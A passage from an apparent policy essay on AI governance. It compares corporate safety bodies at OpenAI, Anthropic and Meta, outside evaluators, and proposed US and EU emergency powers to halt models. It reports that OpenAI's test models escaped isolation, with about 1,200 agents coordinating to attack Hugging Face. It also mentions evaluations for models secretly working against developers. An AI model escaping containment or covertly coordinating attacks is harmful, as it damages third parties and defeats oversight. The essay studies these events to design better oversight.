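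OpenAI's board still had the legal power to insist on Altman's dismissal, but doing so would have left the company with hardly any engineers. Nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many employees also stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares. Other investors pressed for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

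The board also published almost no evidence for its accusation, which made it hard for anyone to take its side. Employees who might have agreed with the directors had no clear breach to point to, and each could see colleagues signing the letter against the board. The dismissal might have gone differently if it had been for breaking a specific, published safety rule, though the financial pressure would have been the same. By October 2024, according to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left.

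### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee that could only make recommendations. Altman sat on it with three other directors (OpenAI, 2024). That September the board reorganised the committee without him, under Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

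Caputo identified a weakness in the committee's reliance on an internal Safety Advisory Group to tell it which models are dangerous. OpenAI's leadership, apparently meaning the chief executive, appointed the group's members, who had no protection against removal. An adviser who raised too many alarms could therefore lose the post without any change to the committee. Caputo proposed having the board ratify the appointments, giving members protection against removal, and paying for their work from a separate fund.

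The committee's present powers come largely from two state officials. OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise more capital, and its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have objected. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the concessions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fuller legal text:

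- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the stockholders' returns.
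- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

This is a binding veto, but the memorandum does not protect the committee's members from removal. The nonprofit's board chooses them, and in September 2026 everyone on that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who opposed the restructuring. The company's directors could therefore probably replace the committee's members.

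OpenAI's nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. He could still go to court, because OpenAI also agreed in a memorandum with him that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. A San Francisco court would settle the dispute. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

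### Two delays and a cyberattack

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its requests for more data had held up other releases, and Kolter said there had been no pushback. This is the best evidence that any safety board at an AI company has a working veto. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and the company may have agreed readily because the delays did it little harm.

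On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. It also reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The company took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public.

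The power to halt releases did not help here, because the attack happened during testing. The committee's approval right may well cover testing, since its remit includes model development, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The committee could also stop a test only if it knew about it, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

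The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had dedicated staff. Yet the California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. The directors therefore seem to have had the right to a proper staff without using it, which may be partly because nearly all of them also help to run the company.

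OpenAI's written safety rules have a similar gap. Its older Preparedness Framework covers models that the company uses internally. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, designed to satisfy Californian and European law, which applies mainly to models it has released. OpenAI can face penalties under California's law for breaking the second framework, so the narrower document carries the stronger legal sanction. After the attack, the company slowed some of its training, promised new safeguards and assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

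The committee also gained a member who seems likely to use its powers, the well-known AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment would also give the nonprofit the second separate director that Delaware required it to have within a year.

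In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then appealed to the committee in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and argue that their dismissal has made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but the dismissals matter to the committee whatever the reason for them, because it learns about risks from employees like these and has no evident power to protect them.

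### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, explains that this form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public. The company therefore created a trust with a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how these shares let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. The trustees can now elect four of the seven.

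The trustees serve one-year terms and hold no shares with any financial value. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The other trustees also decide whether to renew a trustee's term. Such short terms would be dangerous if the chief executive made that decision. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health expert, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, none of whom is known mainly for work on AI safety.

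The trust's main power is choosing directors. To stop a release, the trustees would normally have to persuade the directors they elected to vote against it, or replace them with others who would. This is much slower than having a committee that can order a halt itself, and it works only if the trust's directors have a majority on the board.

In October 2026, the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust lacked a board majority because one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving them with three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei, who was chief executive and one of the other three, would have decided. The trustees could regain their majority by filling the vacant seat.

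For years it was unclear how easily stockholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that they could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. But loops found no such power in the company's charter, which requires the trust's consent even to convert its shares into ordinary ones. Any power to override the trust, and the threshold for using it, would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October.

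On 26 October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under the plan in its *Form S-1* (2026), the seven founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, enough to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The trust would keep its four seats but would not fully control one of them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on a TechCrunch report, when the trust fills that designated seat, or removes its director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the employees.

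The founders would thus control three seats and the trust three, and the employees could decide a dispute over the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, and they too own shares whose value could fall if a director favoured a long pause. But they might side with the trustees, since many joined the company because of its concern for safety.

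Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's majority on the board makes it a "controlled company", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trust's voting power has therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that can challenge the trust's choice of director.

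### Anthropic's promise to pause

Nobody outside Anthropic has reported a case of the trust stopping something management wanted. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. The February 2026 revision largely removed that commitment, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Anthropic's chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

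If the most careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the pause may make nobody safer. But a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and the harm will nearly always include losing ground to competitors. A company that can withdraw the promise for that reason has not given anyone a veto. Anthropic's old policy let the board amend it after consulting the trust, so the trustees had no formal power to keep the promise in place.

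Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. By Mowshowitz's reading, the share filing a month earlier had indicated that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

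The delay may do more good than many formal vetoes have done, but management chose it without an order from any outside body and can end it at any time. It is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders currently want, but not much evidence of what would happen if they wanted to go ahead and the trustees objected. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, a Fortune commentary (Sharma, 2026), suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A missed target would test that authority much better than a delay announced by the chief executive.

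### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest-running corporate body that makes binding decisions. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta launched it in 2019, and it took its first cases in 2020. By July 2026 it had issued more than 200 decisions, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026).

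Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members, but the board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money after a decision it dislikes, but it can refuse to add more when the money runs low. This arrangement protects individual decisions better than the board's long-term existence.

The board's veto covers individual posts. In 2023 it ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but this was not binding, and Meta declined. By its count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations, but this counts a small wording change the same as the suspension of a head of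 government.

Meta also makes its largest policy changes without the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened the hateful speech rules that the board applies, without first submitting the changes for review. The board kept all its formal powers and criticised how Meta had made the changes, but it could not reverse them.

Meta has obeyed the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts through several disputes. But G in the earlier inequality is tiny here. Restoring or deleting one post costs Meta almost nothing, so even a small risk of bad publicity is enough to make it comply. A developer that delayed a leading AI model could lose billions of dollars and its market position. The Oversight Board's record is good evidence that a company can set up a credible procedure and publish reasoned decisions, but weak evidence that the company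 would obey an expensive decision.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies create oversight bodies with irrevocable funding, whose members serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. These safeguards would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, because its directors gave in without anyone removing them. But they would give the members of OpenAI's present committee protection they lack.

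### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led to calls for new regulation.

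Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with four organisations provide much less. They differ in scope, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards.
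- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The terms of access affect how much the evaluators can find out. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). They may talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. A researcher told NPR that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects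 to deepen the arrangements. In December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released either.

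As far as is publicly known, no evaluator at either company can stop a training run or a release, but the evaluators have staff whose work may make someone else's veto more useful. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a veto but little visible staff. Transluce will give the committee its full, unredacted findings and can bring disputes over access directly to it. If the committee reads the findings and acts on them, it will depend less on advisers whom the chief executive appoints.

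### Contract, charter and outside enforcement

So far, outside enforcement has protected these bodies more than anything else has. OpenAI's original structure gave its nonprofit board complete control, but that control did not help the directors when staff and investors turned against them. The company then planned to end the nonprofit's oversight. It dropped the plan after two attorneys general got involved. Both had legal powers over charities that OpenAI could not negotiate away.

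The contract behind the committee's approval right would be weak by itself. If the committee halted a model and the company released it anyway, the nonprofit could sue for breach of contract, but its directors would have to authorise a lawsuit against a company that most of them also direct. The same people could also agree to amend the contract. However, California's attorney general must promptly receive a copy of the contract and any material amendment, and he can go to court under the memorandum without asking the directors.

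Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside enforcer. Its rights are in the company's charter, which is harder to change than a safety policy, and the trust can refuse to give up its shares. But under Delaware law, stockholders, not members of the public, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and in this case the founders would hold most of the votes.

However, a company can release a model in an afternoon, while an attorney general could take months to get a court order, which would not recover copies that users had already downloaded or undo an attack. To preserve the committee's veto, the attorney general would have to learn about the dispute in time and persuade a judge to block the release while the case continued, much as Lisa Cook needed a judge to keep her in her seat at the Federal Reserve. The attorneys general also had unusual leverage in 2025,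 when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. They may regain some of it if OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner, because the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a reduction in its own rights.

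## Public AI regulators and licensed auditors under emergency powers

California's attorney general has power over OpenAI because a charity controls the company, and would have no such power over a developer that had never been a charity. American laws written specifically for AI apply to every large developer, but so far they only require companies to publish and report information, and the company still decides whether to release a model.

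### State laws and informal federal approval

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), has applied since January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to law professor Stavros Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

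None of the three states gives an agency a veto. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, puts the maximum penalties at $1 million to $3 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours.

The federal government has no licensing law either. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, but federal approval still seems to carry weight. Gadinis reports that in April Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release, and widened access in July only after the federal government signed off. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration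 already does (*The strongest AI bills yet*, a 2026 comparison of the bills now before Congress).

An informal veto of this kind can work, presumably because developers want the government's goodwill. But no statute sets the standard or gives the company a hearing, and officials can quietly waive the veto for a developer they favour.

### The EU AI Act's exceptions

The European Union's AI Act gives public bodies more power, mostly after a system is released. A company must assess a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, before selling it. For most such systems, the company does this itself, and national market surveillance authorities can later order a withdrawal. Companies can release general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, without permission. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of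 its worldwide turnover if it refuses.

Article 2(3) excludes a large class of systems from the Act, namely those supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as governments. The Act does not apply to a face-recognition system that an intelligence service uses only against foreign spies. If the service lends the system to police looking for shoplifters, the Act applies to that use. But the government that wants the exemption is the first to judge which uses count as national security, and the authority may never hear of a classified system. In the imaginary Contracts Office example, ministries had the same freedom to decide what counted as reconstruction.

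Article 46, which is narrower, lets a market surveillance authority allow a high-risk system into use before the normal assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. It does not require a declared emergency. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The permission is temporary, and other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

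In urgent cases, Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets police and civil protection services start using a high-risk AI system without permission, provided they ask for it "without undue delay" during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. Judge Vinson's 2007 wiretapping order similarly let the National Security Agency act first, but it required an explanation within three weeks, while Article 46 sets no fixed deadline.

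The arrangement depends on an authority willing to refuse. For most police systems, the Act requires that authority to be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence. Those guarantees have already failed once, in Hungary, which ended its data protection commissioner's term almost three years early, at the end of 2011. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this unlawful in 2014, but by then a successor had long been in office.

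The EU has also proposed delaying some of the Act's deadlines. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) lists this proposal among several recent retreats from AI regulation.

### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

American legislators moved quickly towards a veto. According to IAPP, a House draft in June relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency the power to block a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This is roughly a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single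 incident. The model would have to be helping someone make a weapon, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without real human oversight, or evading control.

In a hypothetical case, the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March. The Secretary needs no technical assessment at this stage and can skip the usual warning by finding the danger too urgent. On 6 March, the developer asks for a hearing. The Secretary must hold one, possibly before an officer the Secretary chooses, and decide by 5 April. The provisional order expires on 12 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times but must make a new finding each time.

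Until there is a final order, courts may review the provisional order only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer in the example would be halted for six weeks before it could bring an ordinary legal challenge. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, the developer could never bring one, though the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Once there is a final order, a federal court in Washington must hear the case quickly, and the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

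Six weeks is a long time for a company in a race, though not for everyone else, and a model attacking other people's computers could do most of its damage in days. This power seems reasonably well designed for stopping a runaway system. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years.

But all of these procedures protect a developer from a Secretary who halts too many models. They do nothing about a Secretary who declines to halt a model that the President wants, and the President can dismiss the Secretary at will. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. After *Slaughter*,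 Congress might still be able to protect such a subordinate from dismissal, but the Under Secretary would only have the power to advise.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the power, because it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The Secretary could not act on a danger that came from the army's lawful use of a model. An unlawful use would still count, but in 2001 a single Justice Department lawyer, working in secret, was enough to satisfy the White House that its wiretapping programme was lawful.

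The other clause makes these orders the only way for anyone in the government, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. If the courts upheld the clause, it would be a real limit on emergency rule, because a president could not cite this risk to shut down a disfavoured company's models under a general emergency statute, though it would not stop a president who gave a different reason.

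Closing off other powers also has a drawback. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

### Approval, deadlines and staff

By December, Congress had three serious bills before it, none of which has passed. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave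 stronger state laws in place. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would have overridden state laws in exchange for a similar power to block models.

The SAFE draft is the most demanding of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models grew in capability. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and an emergency power for "serious and immediate" dangers.

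That emergency power would begin almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt models without the standards and resident evaluators meant to show when a halt is necessary. Even a Secretary acting in good faith would have to guess more often, and it would be harder to contradict one who was acting in bad faith.

MONITOR would require a licence before each advanced model's release, whereas FRONTIER's emergency power allows release unless the Secretary acts. Under MONITOR, an official who wants to favour a developer would therefore have to sign an approval rather than simply do nothing.

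Deadlines can weaken a review requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that requires CAISI to evaluate every model before release but gives it no power to block one. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

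For example, suppose developers submit twelve models a year and CAISI has enough staff to evaluate eight. Four models are released unexamined. If a hostile administration halves the staff, eight are released unexamined, and no one has had to change the law or overrule an evaluator. If the law instead required approval before release, the same cut would leave eight models waiting, including those of companies the administration liked. The default matters in the same way for the quorum rules discussed earlier, because cutting a body's staff or leaving its seats vacant helps a ruler only if decisions go ahead without the body's approval.

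In all of these bills, the people who decide work in a department whose head the President can dismiss. Licensing would make a bad approval more visible without making the approver independent.

### Sunstein's commission

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wants a separate commission to regulate AI. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he suggests that it have five members, arguing that several people deliberate better than one. The commission could investigate, make rules and impose penalties, and might also issue licences. He thinks there is a good argument for making it independent, to reduce political pressure.

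Sunstein also thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress still has the authority to do so after *Slaughter*. A commission that makes rules and penalises companies closely resembles the Federal Trade Commission, and it lacks the kind of eighteenth-century precedent that protected the Federal Reserve. As a substitute, he proposes that the President publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though he accepts that nobody could enforce this.

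Such a promise could still help. A president who had made it would find it harder to pass off a dismissal as routine, and critics could point to a clear breach. But it would restrain only a president who cares about being accused of breaking it, and each successor would probably have to renew it. Three days after Sunstein's essay appeared, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He seems unlikely to promise to respect the commission's independence.

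Sunstein nevertheless wants the commission to have explicit power to issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, "with judicial review (probably)". Suppose it votes three to two to halt a model that the President wants the army to have. The President dismisses one of the three and leaves the seat empty. When the order comes up for renewal, the vote is two to two, and the halt lapses. Judicial review would help little, because American courts rarely compel an agency to act when it has chosen not to.

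Now suppose the President wants to halt a model made by a company that has annoyed him, and three members refuse. He could replace them and get the order. In this case, though, the company could sue, and a judge could examine whether the threat was real. Judicial review therefore protects against the misuse of an emergency power much better than against the failure to use it, which is a good reason to drop Sunstein's "probably".

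Congress could respond by giving one body the power to investigate models and leaving the power to halt them with the Secretary, since it can probably still protect officials who only investigate and report. The protected body would test models and publish its conclusions, and the Secretary would then have to halt a model or explain publicly why not. The public would still have no binding veto against the President, but the government could no longer claim that nobody had known of the danger.

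### Standards from outside the government

Gadinis draws a different lesson from *Slaughter*. Since a federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, he wants an independent private body to write the standards and private auditors to check that developers follow them. His model is international accounting. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, which operated like a club for a quarter of a century. It changed because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 its members worked full time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

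Such a body is hard for one president to capture because its users are spread over many countries. But by Gadinis's own account, the committee became independent because a public regulator insisted on it. And a standard stops a release only if a law forbids releases that fail it, which again requires a public enforcer whose head can be dismissed.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version with more power. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to an industry-funded standards body, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of release in the United States. He based the proposal on FINRA, the broker-funded body that regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision. The White House was reviewing a similar plan developed with the Treasury Secretary, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026).

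The Council's experts worry that if firms pay for their own evaluation, evaluators will have the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. They also worry about secrecy. Unlike FINRA's examinations, tests of frontier models would produce findings with national security value, and the body could become an informal branch of the intelligence services. In an emergency, the findings' security value would give the government a reason to classify the results that outsiders need. The experts recommend that industry pay for shared testing equipment, and that no AI company's money influence the safety standards.

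### Auditors whom developers choose

The FRONTIER Act relies on "independent verification organisations", private firms that a government licenses to assess developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that detailed technical rules in a statute would soon be out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved inadequate.

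The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* replies that the developers would usually select and pay the verifiers. A strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one, so competition could just as easily lower standards as raise them.

A hypothetical example shows how strong a verifier's temptation to be lenient could be. The verifier has three clients, each paying $10 million a year, and one client's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. If the verifier refuses to certify the model, the client leaves and the verifier loses $10 million a year. If it certifies the model and the disaster happens, it loses its licence and, say, five years of fees from all three clients, or $150 million. The expected loss from certifying is 2 percent of that, or $3 million, which is less than one year of the client's fees.

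Liability would change a verifier's incentives, but the July bill largely removes it. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of pandemic drugs and vaccines.

The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer covering the same model in full would face an expected loss of $20 million, so it would want safeguards or a much higher premium, or would refuse to insure the model. Its refusal would be more believable than an auditor's because its own money would be at stake. But an emergency government could defeat this check by promising to cover the losses itself, without taking any action against the insurer.

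Licensed verifiers also depend on the state. Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary grants and revokes licences, and can revoke one because technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. AI changes every few months, so an unfriendly official could make that claim about almost any verifier. The findings the bill lists for a licence include independence from the AI industry but not from the government. A verifier that is too strict with developers could therefore lose customers, and could also lose its licence if the President needs one of those developers.

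Several states have considered running their own licensing schemes for verifiers. The institute reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help developers in court, and that Virginia is studying the idea. California's version failed in 2026. The president cannot dismiss state officials, so state schemes would be a useful backup if a federal regulator failed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) made this argument for the June draft, under which state attorneys general would share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

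The July text weakened that reserve. While a case by the US Attorney General was pending, no state could begin its own case against the same developer over the same violations, and existing state cases on those violations would stop. The states could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore bring a weak case, lose it on the merits and prevent the states from pursuing those violations.

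### Security claims so far

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 to test advanced models, never had a veto. The government still dismantled and repurposed it in less than two years, Wallsten writes. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, describes its 2025 replacement, CAISI, as a creation of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Because no statute had established the institute, Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to remake it. The June House draft would have put CAISI into law with $100 million a year. A later administration would then have needed Congress to abolish it, but not to change its leadership.

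Security agencies also take an interest in what developers discover. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Better standards help everyone, but the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it also benefits from knowing about weaknesses that others don't. If it asked a developer to keep a finding secret, the request might well be sensible, because criminals could use a published way to break common encryption before anyone could replace that encryption. An outside body with security clearance would be better placed than the agency to judge whether secrecy protected the public or mainly preserved the agency's advantage.

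Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department had a dispute over Dario Amodei's refusal to supply the company's models to the government for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". According to Just Security, some commentators saw this as political retaliation and possibly a violation of constitutional rights. The military had already used an Anthropic model in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

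Anthropic had no public mandate to decide how the army should fight, and a government can fairly object to a supplier that sets military policy by contract. But the company was acting as an enforcer in the sense used earlier, because the government needed its cooperation. Whatever the department intended, a label like this makes refusing riskier for every other developer too.

### Stopping AI and compelling its use

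Emergency powers to stop AI need different safeguards from emergency powers to compel its use. The bills in Congress deal almost entirely with stopping it. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Misuse of such a power usually causes delay and lost money, which a court can later partly remedy.

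If a government forces a developer to supply a model for mass surveillance without the developer's limits, it can use the model against the judges and journalists who might object, and cause harm that no later ruling can repair. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the President require companies to give priority to contracts for national defence. It is less clear whether he could use the Act to make a developer remove a model's safety limits. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would not restrain him, because it covers only actions that limit a developer's work.

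The two powers can also merge in practice. A Secretary who may halt a company's main product for up to 45 days, without ordinary court review, could offer not to issue the order if the company supplies the version the army wants. The bill requires at least a preliminary judgement that the risk is real, and the Secretary must send Congress the order and its basis within three days, but if the threat is unspoken, there would be no order to send. Allowing a judge to suspend a provisional order within days would weaken the threat, but it would also slow the response somewhat when the danger is genuine.

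The surveillance court is the closest existing precedent for overseeing compelled use of AI. A law could let the government compel the use of an AI model in an emergency, but require the government to show a judge with security clearance, within three weeks, what it was using the model for and on what evidence. The judge could order it to stop. Three weeks may be too long for some uses, such as autonomous weapons, which would need permission first. The court could also review only the uses it knew about, a limit that left the surveillance court unable to check the secret wiretapping programme.

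## How advanced AI changes enforcement, with a worked test of a safety board

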